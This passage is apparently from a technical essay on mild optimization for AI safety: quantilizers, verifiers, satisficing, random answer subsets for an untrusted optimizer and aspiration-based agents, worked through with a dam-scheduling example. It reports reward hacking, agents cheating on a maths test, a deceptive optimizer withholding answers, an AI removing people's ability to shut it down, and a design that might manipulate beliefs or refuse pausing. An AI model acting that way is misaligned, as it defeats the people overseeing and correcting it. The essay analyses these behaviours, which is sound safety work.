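The base can also change from year to year. Suppose the dam's owner allows each year's AI a likelihood ratio of 64 relative to the previous year's AI. Each step is 6 bits, but after ten years the ratio to the human operators could be 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Updating the base is reasonable if the owner first studies what the new schedules do to the river. Otherwise the measured pressure stays at 6 bits a year while the operators' record becomes irrelevant.

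## Quantilized selection among verified options

If a cap on the likelihood ratio limits harm that nobody listed, designers can start from the cap and ask how an AI should choose under it. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an answer in her 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI described a quantilizer that uses human actions as its base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

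### The algorithm and its guarantee

A quantilizer needs a base distribution π₀, an objective *U* and a fraction *q*. It works as follows:

1. Rank all outputs by *U*, best first.
2. Go down the ranking until the outputs have a total base probability of *q*.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the last output would take the total past *q*, only part of its probability counts. Suppose the dam's operators use four schedules, and *q* is 10 per cent:

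| Schedule | Monthly revenue | Operators' frequency | Quantilizer's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow | £3.0 million | 50% | 0% |
| Mild peaks | £3.2 million | 30% | 0% |
| Strong peaks | £3.4 million | 15% | 50% |
| Two bursts a day | £3.5 million | 5% | 50% |

The bursts supply half of the top 10 per cent, and strong peaks supply the rest. With *q* at 100 per cent, the quantilizer would copy the operators. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer, but only over schedules the operators sometimes run.

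By construction, the quantilizer's probability for any output *a* satisfies π(*a*) ≤ π₀(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying both sides by any nonnegative harm *c*(*a*) and summing over all outputs shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the base's. This is the earlier bound on unlisted harm, with the likelihood ratio capped at 1/*q*. If only the bursts do damage, worth £2,000 a month, the operators cause £100 on average and the quantilizer £1,000, exactly ten times as much. If only the steady flow does damage, the quantilizer causes none.

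### Why no other rule does better

Among all rules with this guarantee, the quantilizer scores highest on the objective. Suppose another rule gives some output *a*\* a probability above π₀(*a*\*)/*q*. If only *a*\* causes harm, and the harm has size 1/π₀(*a*\*), then the average harm is 1 under the base but more than 1/*q* under the other rule, which breaks the guarantee. So any rule that keeps the guarantee for every possible harm must cap the probability of each output *a* at π₀(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer scores highest under this cap because it gives the best output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

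*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a problem with the more common approach of combining the objective and resemblance to human behaviour into one score. If the system always picks the output with the highest combined score, the harm from that output could be enormous without much raising the average harm of human behaviour. When outputs vary continuously, any exact output has a base probability of zero, so the harm has no bound.

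### Adding the verifier

To combine the two safeguards, the dam's engineers draw schedules from the base, keep those the verifier certifies, and choose at random from the most profitable fraction *q* of those. If a share *s* of the base passes, verification makes each certified schedule up to 1/*s* times as likely, and the quantilizer multiplies this by up to 1/*q*, for a combined factor of up to 1/(*qs*). With *s* at 1 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, the combined factor is up to 1,000.

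The proof and the factor limit different harms. Every certified schedule has a modelled flood risk of at most 1 in 1,000, so the factor is irrelevant to that risk. The factor covers what the proof leaves out, namely the fish, the weakened embankment and the storm on day 31, as long as *c* includes them. If the operators' ordinary schedules cause an average of £50 of such harm a month, the AI's will cause an average of at most £50,000. The average reaches £50,000 only if all the operators' unlisted harm comes from the 1 in 1,000 schedules that the AI favours. If the harm is unrelated to revenue and to passing verification, it stays at £50.

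Verification alone can raise the factor to the owner's limit. If the owner accepts a factor of at most 100 and *s* is 1 per cent, *q* must be 100 per cent, which means running a random certified schedule. There are two ways to allow a smaller *q*. Engineers could build a better verifier that certifies more of the ordinary schedules that already comply, which raises *s*. Or ecologists and dam inspectors could study the certified schedules. Once they know the average harm among these schedules, they can use them as the base, and the factor falls to 1/*q*, which is 10 when *q* is 10 per cent.

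In practice the engineers can draw 1,000 schedules from the base, verify them all and run the most profitable one that passes. As with ordinary best-of-*n* sampling, the factor is at most the number of draws, here 1,000, whatever the value of *s*. With *s* at 1 per cent, about ten schedules pass and the AI takes the most profitable, which is close to choosing with *q* at 10 per cent. The engineers also need a default for when nothing passes, and the bound doesn't cover harm from that default.

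### How safe the base has to be

A guarantee of this kind offers little protection if the base is occasionally disastrous. Suppose the operators have run the dam for 50 years, or 600 months, without a catastrophe. They can be 95 per cent confident only that the monthly risk is below about 1 in 200. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives a number greater than 1, which is no bound on a probability. To keep the AI's monthly risk of an unmodelled catastrophe below 1 in 1,000, the base's risk would have to be below one in a million, and establishing that from a clean record alone would take about 250,000 years. The engineers would need other grounds for trusting the base, such as gates that physically cannot open far enough to destroy the town.

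The harm *c* also has to have a lower limit. An option with an unlisted benefit has a negative harm, which can hide serious damage in the average. Carey extends the guarantee to this case. If the base's average unlisted harm is at most *k*, and no output does more than *B* of unlisted good, the quantilizer's expected unlisted harm is at most:

*k*/*q* + *B*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If *k* = £50 and *q* = 10 per cent, the limit is £500 without hidden benefits. It rises to £9,500 if ordinary schedules can also do £1,000 of good that nobody recorded. Nine schedules in ten might each do £1,000 of good while the tenth does £9,500 of damage. The average net damage would then be £50, but the quantilizer might always choose the tenth schedule. MIRI's announcement likewise warns that quantilizers perform badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

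Carey uses this to work out when quantilizing is the right tool. The answer depends on how good or bad an output can be in ways that the objective leaves out:

| Unlisted effects | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizing |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Either maximizing the objective or copying the base |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Copying the base |

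In the last case, a quantilizer chooses some options less often than the base distribution does, and those may be the options whose benefits offset the damage. The dam probably belongs in the first row, since a schedule can destroy a town but can't do unlimited good by accident. An AI that advises governments or runs companies seems closer to the last row.

The source of the base also matters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing from a uniform base, in which all options are equally likely, among the decision rules it studies. Such a base carries no information about what people consider normal. It is also easy to manipulate, because anyone can make a dangerous schedule a thousand times as likely by listing it in a thousand trivially different versions. In a base built from human behaviour, those versions would share the small probability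 of the original.

A human base may also discourage the AI from handing its job to something more dangerous. An AI that only has to reach a good result could build a maximizer to do it. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if doing so is very unlikely under the base. If operators would give an untested program control of the gates in one month out of a billion, a quantilizer that can raise the probability of any action by at most a factor of 1,000 would do so with a probability of at most one in a million.

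### Choosing *q*

A smaller *q* raises revenue but allows more harm. Suppose the revenues of certified schedules are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £200,000, and these schedules cause an average of £10,000 of unlisted harm a month.

| *q* | Extra revenue over a random certified schedule | Most unlisted harm possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £0 | £10,000 | −£10,000 |
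| 50% | £160,000 | £20,000 | £140,000 |
| 10% | £351,000 | £100,000 | £251,000 |
| 5% | £413,000 | £200,000 | £213,000 |
| 1% | £533,000 | £1 million | −£467,000 |

The best guarantee is at about 10 per cent. Below that, the allowance for harm grows faster than the revenue. If all schedules earned nearly the same, copying the base would be best, because selection would add risk for almost no gain.

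These are worst cases, and the actual result depends on where the harmful schedules lie in the ranking. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the 50 harmful ones had the highest scores. If all the outputs are equally likely under the base, a quantilizer with *q* at 10 per cent picks a harmful one 5 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent it does so half the time, and at 0.5 per cent every time. A *q* of 50 per cent would be safer than any of these, but most of its choices would be mediocre. If high revenue requires draining the river, every schedule in the top tenth is harmful, and quantilizing achieves nothing because the objective itself is at fault.

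*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. Picking at random among the high-reward states works well if few of them are corrupt. The paper also notes that randomizing would gain nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring outputs, even though they seem the most suspicious, because its guarantee requires only that average harm under the base be low. That condition gives no reason to suspect one part of the ranking more than another. Engineers who expect harm to concentrate at the very top can discard the top 1 per cent and draw from the next 9 per cent. In the example, this removes all 50 harmful outputs and raises the worst-case factor only from 10 to about 11.

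### Repeated choices

Suppose the operators release a large burst on one day in ten, choosing independently each day. A single burst is harmless, but ten in a row undermine the river bank. Under the operators, the chance of a burst on every day of a given ten-day period is 1 in 10 billion. If an AI instead quantilizes each day separately with *q* at 10 per cent, and the bursts are the most profitable tenth of each day's options, it releases one every day and the bank collapses within ten days. The AI is only 10 times as likely as the operators to release a burst on any one day, but these factors multiply, making it 10¹⁰ times as likely to release ten in a row.

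Quantilizing whole ten-day schedules avoids this. The factor is then 10 for the entire period, and the chance of ten bursts in a row is at most one in a billion. However, the AI must draw complete policies from a base and compare them. If it instead divides the same factor among many small steps, it can do almost no selection at each one. With 720 hourly decisions in a month and an overall factor of 10, each hour's *q* must be at least about 99.7 per cent, so the AI could discard only the worst 0.3 per cent of options each hour.

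The compounding depends on the kind of harm. If each burst did £100 of damage regardless of the others, the operators would cause £100 of damage in ten days on average, and the daily quantilizer £1,000. The factor stays at 10 for harm that adds up over independent decisions. But the engineers would have to know that the harm adds up this way, and the guarantee was meant to cover harms they don't understand.

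Designers have an intermediate option if the process has known rules and a finite number of states, and the harm is a sum of penalties for the states visited. They can limit how much more often the AI visits any state than the base does, and a computer can find the best policy for a given trade-off in a reasonable time. The states have to record whatever affects the harm, so this limit would protect the bank if the model counted consecutive bursts, but not if it recorded only today's flow.

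### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks, with small neural networks by today's standards. Each task had a proxy reward that the system could see and a true reward that it could not:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | How the maximizer gamed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
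| Make a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The results are based on five training runs of each quantilizer.

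The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true reward in all three tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with *q* at 1 per cent, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. This was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Only Pinball had a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true reward, yet quantilizing helped most on the hopping task.

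Carey suggests that practice may depart from theory because the networks were trained only on samples from the base distribution and imitated those imperfectly. The shortage of data may have been severe, since the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is about four games. The experiments give reason to prefer quantilizing to maximizing a bad proxy, but little reason to prefer it to copying competent people.

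### Newer tests

Recent experiments mostly use relatives of the quantilizer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a verified system. A simulated robot sampled up to 75 candidate movements at a time, and a second simulator predicted the progress and safety of each. Khattar and colleagues tested both an accurate version of the second simulator and versions with deliberate errors. With the accurate version, choosing the best of 75 candidates instead of taking a single sample cut the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 per cent. With the faulty versions, the share fell only to 9.1 per cent.

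They then kept only the candidates that a faulty simulator predicted to be safe, and took the one with the best task score. The number of decisions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No filter based on the simulator's predictions could have removed these decisions. The cap on the likelihood ratio rose from 5 to 75 over the same range, so the number of unsafe decisions grew much less than the worst case allows.

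Softer selection helped a little. Instead of always taking the top candidate, the robot drew one at random, with higher scores more likely:

| Error in the simulator | Violations, best of 75 | Violations, softer choice | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, softer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 7.8% | 5.2% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 9.5% | 7.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
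| Object positions off by about 10 cm | 9.8% | 8.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each row uses a different degree of softness, and no single setting was best throughout. A very soft choice lost most of the benefit of sampling. Engineers who can't see the true safety record would not know which setting to use. The verifier here was also a simulator rather than a proof.

With language models, researchers have mainly changed how best-of-*n* sampling scores its candidates. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes any probability a policy gives an answer in excess of *M* times the answer's probability under the base model. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M* never exceeds that level, so it would incur no penalty. Sriraman and Block prove that their method does not get worse as *n* grows, by their measure of how often it beats the base model. This result does not bound unlisted harm. *From Curiosity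 to Caution* (2026) does not change the sampling and instead lowers the estimated reward of answers that look atypical for the model.

None of these methods is a quantilizer in Taylor's sense. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* (last edited in December 2024) describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Generative models as quantilizers

A language model trained on human writing can serve as the base distribution for a quantilizer. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn suggests prompting such a model with a task and a description of a good person who wants to do it. The output should resemble what that person would propose. Sampling many proposals and keeping the best gives an approximate quantilizer.

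A prompt can also do the selecting by itself. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of operators' schedules, each labelled with its revenue, and the engineers ask for one from the top 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of schedule *a* given a condition *E* is:

P(*a* | *E*) = π₀(*a*) × P(*E* | *a*) / P(*E*) ≤ π₀(*a*) / P(*E*)

Sampling on the condition that an option is in the top 5 per cent is quantilization, and it can make a harmful plan at most 20 times as likely. For any condition, the maximum factor is one divided by the condition's probability. If one text in 10,000 fits the description "written by an extremely capable engineer", asking for such a text can make a harmful plan up to 10,000 times as likely, before anyone ranks the results.

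This is why Jermyn doubts that quantilizing adds much. One sample is about as safe and as capable as a person. More samples or a more demanding prompt increase capability by favoring outputs that the base rarely produces, which weakens the guarantee at the same rate. These rare outputs may also be of a worse kind, since a model asked for an impossibly brilliant plan may imitate a deceptive AI from its training data instead of a brilliant human. The method also takes a lot of compute, because 20 bits of selection require about a million samples. A commenter suggested that developers could avoid repeating this sampling each time by training a second model on the selected outputs.

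The inequality also assumes that the model computes the conditional probabilities correctly. A trained network only approximates them, and its training data contains the fewest examples of the rare conditions that engineers would most like to use.

The commenter who suggested a second model thought the base was a bigger weakness, because the training data are not safe. Another commenter objected that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. The factor still holds in that case, but it multiplies an average that may be huge or infinite and that nobody can estimate from ordinary samples.

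The problem takes a simpler form for developers who start from a current AI agent instead of a plain imitator of human text, because reinforcement learning has already moved the agent away from its human base. In the mathematics test by Phan and colleagues, every agent opened the link to somebody else's proof in at least 52 per cent of attempts. A quantilizer built on any of those agents, even with *q* at 10 per cent, would have no guarantee against cheating, because its upper bound on the probability of cheating would be at least ten times 52 per cent, which is more than 1.

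## Satisficing and random choice within the safe set

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that people trust. Without one, designers can still keep an AI from maximizing by telling it how much is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this idea by ruling out unbounded scores for the state of the world in their safety specifications. They want an AI to be able to satisfy the specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

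### Bounded specifications

An upper bound on the score doesn't by itself relieve the pressure to keep optimizing. Suppose an AI that protects the town scores *n*/(*n* + 1) for building *n* metres of flood wall. The score never reaches 1, but every extra metre raises it, so the AI always has a reason to build more. Similarly, an AI that maximizes the probability of a dry town can keep using resources to raise it from 99.9 per cent to 99.999. A specification relieves the pressure only if the AI can reach the required level and gains nothing by exceeding it. The dam's flood limit meets this condition, since a schedule with a flood probability of 1 in 2,000 satisfies it no better than one with 1 in 1,000.

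However, the AI still maximizes revenue among the schedules that satisfy the flood limit. The pressure ends only if the AI maximizes nothing once it has met the specification, so revenue also needs a level that counts as sufficient.

### Simon's satisficing

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) describes someone who decides how good an option to look for, then takes the first one they find that is at least that good. Simon called this *satisficing*. A homeowner who wants £300,000 satisfices by accepting the first offer of at least that much.

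Simon was explaining how people and firms decide with little information and limited computing power, not proposing a safety measure, but one of his points is useful for safety. A decision maker can look for the best solution in a simplified world or a satisfactory one in a more realistic world. Engineers who don't need the most profitable schedule could use the computing time they save for a world model that includes fish.

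The standard has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that when a learner chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, its exploration does not settle if the standard is too high. If the dam can earn at most £3.5 million a month, an AI with a standard of £4 million may keep searching much as a maximizer would. The standard could adjust with experience, as people's aspirations do, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce. But Simon noted that in the long run this might amount to optimal choice, once the resources spent on searching are counted. A standard that keeps rising could therefore lead the AI back to maximizing.

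### What the standard leaves open

Suppose the dam's AI must earn at least £3.3 million a month. Of the operators' four schedules, strong peaks earn £3.4 million and two bursts a day earn £3.5 million, so both are acceptable. A maximizer would choose the bursts, and a satisficing rule always accepts the maximizer's choice if any option reaches the standard.

Satisficing also ignores everything the standard leaves out. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel room for at most $150. The rule treats rooms at $149 and $1 alike, and a rewards programme makes no difference if the traveller's aspirations don't include one. The dam's AI would likewise have no preference for the schedule that spares the fish.

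The choice then depends on the order of the search. In the earlier problem with morning and evening releases, suppose £100,000 a day is enough. A common method for linear programs moves from corner to corner, starting here with no releases. It usually increases the most profitable quantity first, so it raises the morning release until it reaches the flood limit, at 8 million cubic metres and £112,000. The AI stops there because it has earned enough. It never considers releasing 5 million in the morning and 5 million in the evening, which would have earned £110,000 and left a margin below the flood limit.

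The maze solver that Majumdar and colleagues tested was a satisficer in this sense, and the first strategy it accepted was to park in the other robot's corner.

### Turning into a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. His satisficer needs a certain level of *expected* utility, so if it values each paperclip equally and its target is nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten.

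Armstrong compares a maximizer and a satisficer with the same utility function *U*. Expected *U* is at least as high with the maximizer, because it always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by rewriting itself as a maximizer. This is easier than following the plan if the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.

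This shows only that a satisficer may become a maximizer. One commenter gave a case where it must. A game-show contestant with a target of 9 paperclips gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9 or wait for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would wait, which raises the expected prize to 9. She can therefore reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

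Other commenters objected that she could instead choose a whole strategy in advance and plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong accepted this but pointed out that she would then already be behaving like a maximizer. That is true in this example, but such an agent need not maximize in general, because when several strategies reach the target, it can still use its original rule to choose between them.

Another objection is that Armstrong's definition allows gambles that almost certainly produce nothing. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips meets Armstrong's target of 9 because its expected value is 10. If designers cap the value of each outcome at 9 before averaging, the gamble becomes nearly worthless. A maximizer of uncapped paperclips would still take it, so it would be a poor replacement for the capped agent. Armstrong answered that the capped agent is already a maximizer of a bounded utility function.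 It might keep recounting its paperclips to become slightly more certain that it has enough.

The dam's AI cannot rewrite itself if it can only produce lists of gate positions. The argument applies more to an AI that can write programs or hire other systems, because it could build a maximizing helper that might continue after the satisficer has stopped. Even if the gates accept only certified schedules, the helper would pick the most profitable one, and the designers would have gained nothing by making the original AI satisfice.

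An upper limit on the target rules out the pure maximizer. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong considers agents that keep expected utility within a range. A maximizer would overshoot the range, so an agent can no longer meet its goal by becoming one. But the agent may still mix an extreme policy with a useless one. If the dam's expected revenue must be between £3.2 million and £3.3 million, the AI could run two bursts a day in 93 per cent of months and let all the water bypass the turbines in the rest. Expected revenue is then £3.26 million, which is within the range. The agent may also have a reason to avoid information that would push its estimate outside the range, such as a rainfall reading.

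### Choosing uniformly at random

Designers could make the AI choose from the acceptable options with equal probability. Unlike the randomization that lets an AI use up its risk budget, this random choice doesn't serve the objective. But the probability of each outcome depends on what counts as one option.

Suppose the AI chooses among 40-bit control programs. The certified programs that earn enough produce 16 patterns of flow, one of which leaves the river dry every night. A 20-bit rule, "shut the turbines whenever the price is low", produces that pattern. The other 15 patterns take 26 bits each because they need extra instructions to protect the river. The remaining bits can have any value without affecting the dam, so 2²⁰ programs produce the dry pattern and 2¹⁴ produce each of the others.

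| What the AI counts | Dry river | Other 15 patterns together | Chance of a dry river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of flow | 1 | 15 | 6% |
| Programs | 1,048,576 | 245,760 | 81% |

Both draws are uniform over the same acceptable behaviour, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one way of counting over the other. A uniform draw over programs tends to select ones with few protections, because every protective instruction fixes bits that could otherwise vary freely.

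Giving every outcome equal weight can also go badly. Suppose every schedule with an hourly flow between 0 and 100 cubic metres per second is certified and earns enough. The river needs at least 10 cubic metres per second for eight hours each night, or 240 hours in a month. If the AI draws each hour's flow uniformly at random from the range, the chance that the river has enough water in all 240 hours is 0.9²⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion. Random choice doesn't favour schedules that harm the river, but it will almost certainly leave too little water for the fish at some point. A quantilizer based on the operators' habits would do better, because operators rarely change the flow at random every hour.

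### Random subsets for an untrusted optimizer

*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes using randomness to restrict an optimizer that its users don't trust. The users would accept any answer that meets a certain standard, but they fear that the optimizer has another aim and will pick an acceptable answer that serves it. They therefore choose a random subset of all possible answers and require the optimizer to answer from it. If dangerous answers are rare enough among the acceptable ones, a subset of the right size will probably contain some acceptable answers, none of them dangerous. In that case, even a perfect optimizer can't return a dangerous answer that passes.

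In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 50 of which do serious harm, an optimizer that wanted to do harm would succeed every time. A random subset changes the odds:

| Share of outputs kept | Outputs left on average | Chance that a harmful one is left | Chance that nothing is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 39% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 37% |

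When about one output is left, the optimizer has hardly any choice, so the method approaches a uniform random draw. Like a uniform draw, it therefore depends on how outputs are described. If the optimizer can express one harmful plan in a million slightly different ways, a subset that should have excluded the plan may contain several versions of it.

The proposal does not say how large the subset should be in practice. When the optimizer returns nothing, its users may be tempted to try a larger subset, and a deceptive optimizer could withhold acceptable answers until the subset is large enough to include a dangerous one. The post recommends the method only as a last resort.

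Its main assumption is that dangerous answers are rare among acceptable ones. A commenter objected that careless answers are common. For instance, most plans for a large computing project will have security flaws unless someone works hard to prevent them, and an answer can omit that work without any hostile intent behind it. The post's author replied that ordinary accidents and human attackers are much easier to defend against than a hostile, very capable optimizer, so removing the optimizer's influence is still a large gain. This seems right if people also check the answer for ordinary faults. Random choice doesn't help the dam's fish, because almost every random schedule harms them and nobody is checking for that.

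### Aspiration-based designs

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that have a target range instead of a quantity to maximize. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, set out the method. The user specifies an *aspiration set*, the acceptable values for the expected total of one or more measures. With a single measure, such as revenue, the set is an interval. The agent then works as follows:

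1. For each state and action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that remain possible.
2. For each action it is considering, it shifts the target interval into the range possible after that action, and shrinks the interval if it doesn't fit.
3. It picks an action using additional criteria, such as safety. If that action's interval is too low or too high, it sometimes takes another action that errs in the opposite direction, so that the average is on target.
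4. Once it sees what happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range of possible totals.

Suppose the dam's target for the month is £3.05 million to £3.15 million, and the AI considers a plan that earns £1.6 million in the first half. The second half will be wet or dry with equal probability. The AI could then earn between £1 million and £2 million if it is wet, or between £0.8 million and £1.4 million if it is dry. The plan's possible expected totals for the month therefore run from £2.5 million to £3.3 million. The middle of the target, £3.1 million, is three-quarters of the way up this range, so the AI aims three-quarters of the way up the range for the second half too:

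| Second half | Possible revenue | New target | Middle of the target for the whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | £1.0–2.0 million | £1.70–1.80 million | £3.35 million |
| Dry | £0.8–1.4 million | £1.20–1.30 million | £2.85 million |

The average is £3.1 million, as required, although neither kind of month ends within the original interval. The guarantee covers only the expected total, and only if the world model is correct.

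Sometimes the AI has to choose randomly between actions. If a cautious schedule can't be expected to earn more than £2.9 million and the only alternative earns at least £3.3 million, the AI can pick either with equal probability, aiming for £2.85 million with the first and £3.35 million with the second, which averages £3.1 million. Armstrong's mixture of an extreme policy and a useless one would also meet the guarantee, so the criteria in the third step matter a lot.

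With several measures, the aspiration set is a region instead of an interval, and the agent tracks a matching region from step to step. If one measure is whether a flood happens, the set can require both revenue within a given range and a flood probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If the target is "at least £3.3 million", with no upper limit, the agent starts as a satisficer. As its targets shrink, they may exclude the highest possible totals, and the agent then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

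Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing among the actions that keep the agent on target. It could stay close to a default policy learned from people, or prefer actions that make the total less variable. It could also avoid states with a high *disordering potential*, where it could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or tried to. They warn against strictly minimizing any of these measures, since that would be another form of optimization. Their agent instead picks actions at random, with safer-looking ones more likely.

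Even simple criteria meant to moderate an agent's behavior can lead to the extreme actions they were supposed to prevent. In one of the project's toy problems, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick up to six a day. A criterion meant to keep its targets moderate made it pick six on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. Another, meant to keep each day's picking moderate, made it wait four days, pick two, and then pick six on each of the last two days. Both criteria took only one step ahead into account.

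The project's researchers give two reasons for not relying on plain satisficing or quantilizing. Drawing a complete policy at random from all those that meet a standard may take too much computation when a task has many steps. Unsafe policies may also be too common for a random draw to avoid, as with the random schedules for the dam. Dima and colleagues' method addresses the first problem by working step by step. Its safety criteria are meant to address the second, but the apple example shows how hard they are to design.

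### Conflicting goals

A critic of the project replied that the main problem is conflicting goals, not maximization. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still expect people to shut it down, and its surest way to finish may be to take away their ability to interfere. The researchers agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and said they had never offered aspirations as a complete solution. They would have the AI reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps with a human jury approving its plans. They would also set the required probability of success well below 100 per cent, so that the AI doesn't take extreme measures to make success more certain.

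A related proposal tries to address the conflict through the AI's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that increases people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, without always choosing the highest-scoring action. But according to the paper, such an AI might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. The paper leaves open whether this would be bad, because the AI would do these things only when they increased total human power. A newer version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), lists the same side effects. They seem a serious drawback, since people who wanted to stop the AI would have to trust its estimate of their power.

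At the dam, how much revenue conflicts with protecting the river depends on the owner's revenue target. Suppose the dam can earn £3.5 million in a 30-night month if it shuts the turbines every night, and each night it releases water for the fish costs £2,800. A target of £3.45 million leaves enough money for 17 such nights, so the river runs dry on the other 13 whichever acceptable schedule the AI chooses. A target of £3.4 million leaves enough to release water every night, but the AI will do this only if its rule for choosing among acceptable schedules favours schedules that do so.

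## What mild optimization costs in performance

If the dam's owner settles for £3.4 million a month instead of £3.5 million, they lose about 3 per cent of revenue. Someone who needs a proof of a hard theorem can't settle like this, because an almost correct proof is worth very little. Mild optimization therefore reduces performance less when good enough options are common.

### The price of always succeeding

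Suppose a fraction *p* of the base distribution meets a task's standard. A quantilizer draws from the top fraction *q*, so every draw meets the standard if *q* ≤ *p*, but only a share *p*/*q* do if *q* is larger. The quantilizer's expected unlisted harm can be up to 1/*q* times the base distribution's, so if every draw must meet the standard, this upper bound is at least 1/*p* times the base distribution's harm.

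Any other method that always succeeds also makes at least one option at least 1/*p* times as likely as it was under the base, because it puts all its probability on options that together had a probability of only *p*. If the method only has to succeed half the time, the minimum factor is half as large.

With the dam's four schedules, requiring higher earnings weakens the safety bound. Half of the operators' choices earn at least £3.2 million, so requiring that much allows a factor of 2. Requiring £3.4 million raises the factor to 5, and requiring £3.5 million raises it to 20. Only the schedule with two daily bursts earns at least £3.5 million, so at that requirement the quantilizer runs the same schedule as a maximizer.

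In a verified system, *p* is the fraction of options that are both certified and good enough. If 1 in 100 of the operators' schedules can be certified and 1 in 20 of those earn enough, *p* is 1 in 2,000.

The table compares an easy task with a very hard one. The last two rows apply if people want the risk of an unlisted catastrophe to stay below 1 in 1,000 each time the AI acts.

| | *p* = 1/20 | *p* = 10⁻⁹ |
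|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible factor on unlisted harm | 20 | 1 billion |
| Base risk at which the bound becomes useless | 1 in 20 | 1 in a billion |
| Base risk needed for the target | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| Clean trials needed to show this with 95% confidence | 60,000 | 3 trillion |

Sixty thousand trials may be practical for a task that takes a minute, but collecting that many for the dam, at one schedule a month, would take 5,000 years. Nobody could collect three trillion trials, so for the harder task people would need some reason other than a clean record to trust the base.

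These factors are worst cases, and harm unrelated to success stays at the base's level. But to rely on that, engineers would have to know that a harm nobody has listed is unrelated to success.

Finding such rare options also takes computation, about a billion draws on average when *p* is 10⁻⁹. Checking the work in stages can greatly reduce this. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, the AI gets each step right half the time, and a checker tests each step as soon as it is written. The AI then needs about 60 draws on average instead of a billion. The selection is just as strong, though, because each of the 30 checks doubles the finished proof's probability relative to the base distribution, making it 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely.

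### Where good options are common and where they are rare

How much value a milder choice keeps depends on how value is spread across the base. The next table shows what share of the gain over a random draw at *q* = 10⁻⁹ remains at two milder settings.

| Spread of value under the base | Kept at *q* = 10% (factor 10) | Kept at *q* = 0.1% (factor 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Even, between a worst and a best value | 90% | 99.9% |
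| Normal | 28% | 55% |
| Power law (the chance of exceeding *v* is 1/*v*²) | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| One option in a billion works, the rest are worthless | Under 0.000001% | 0.0001% |

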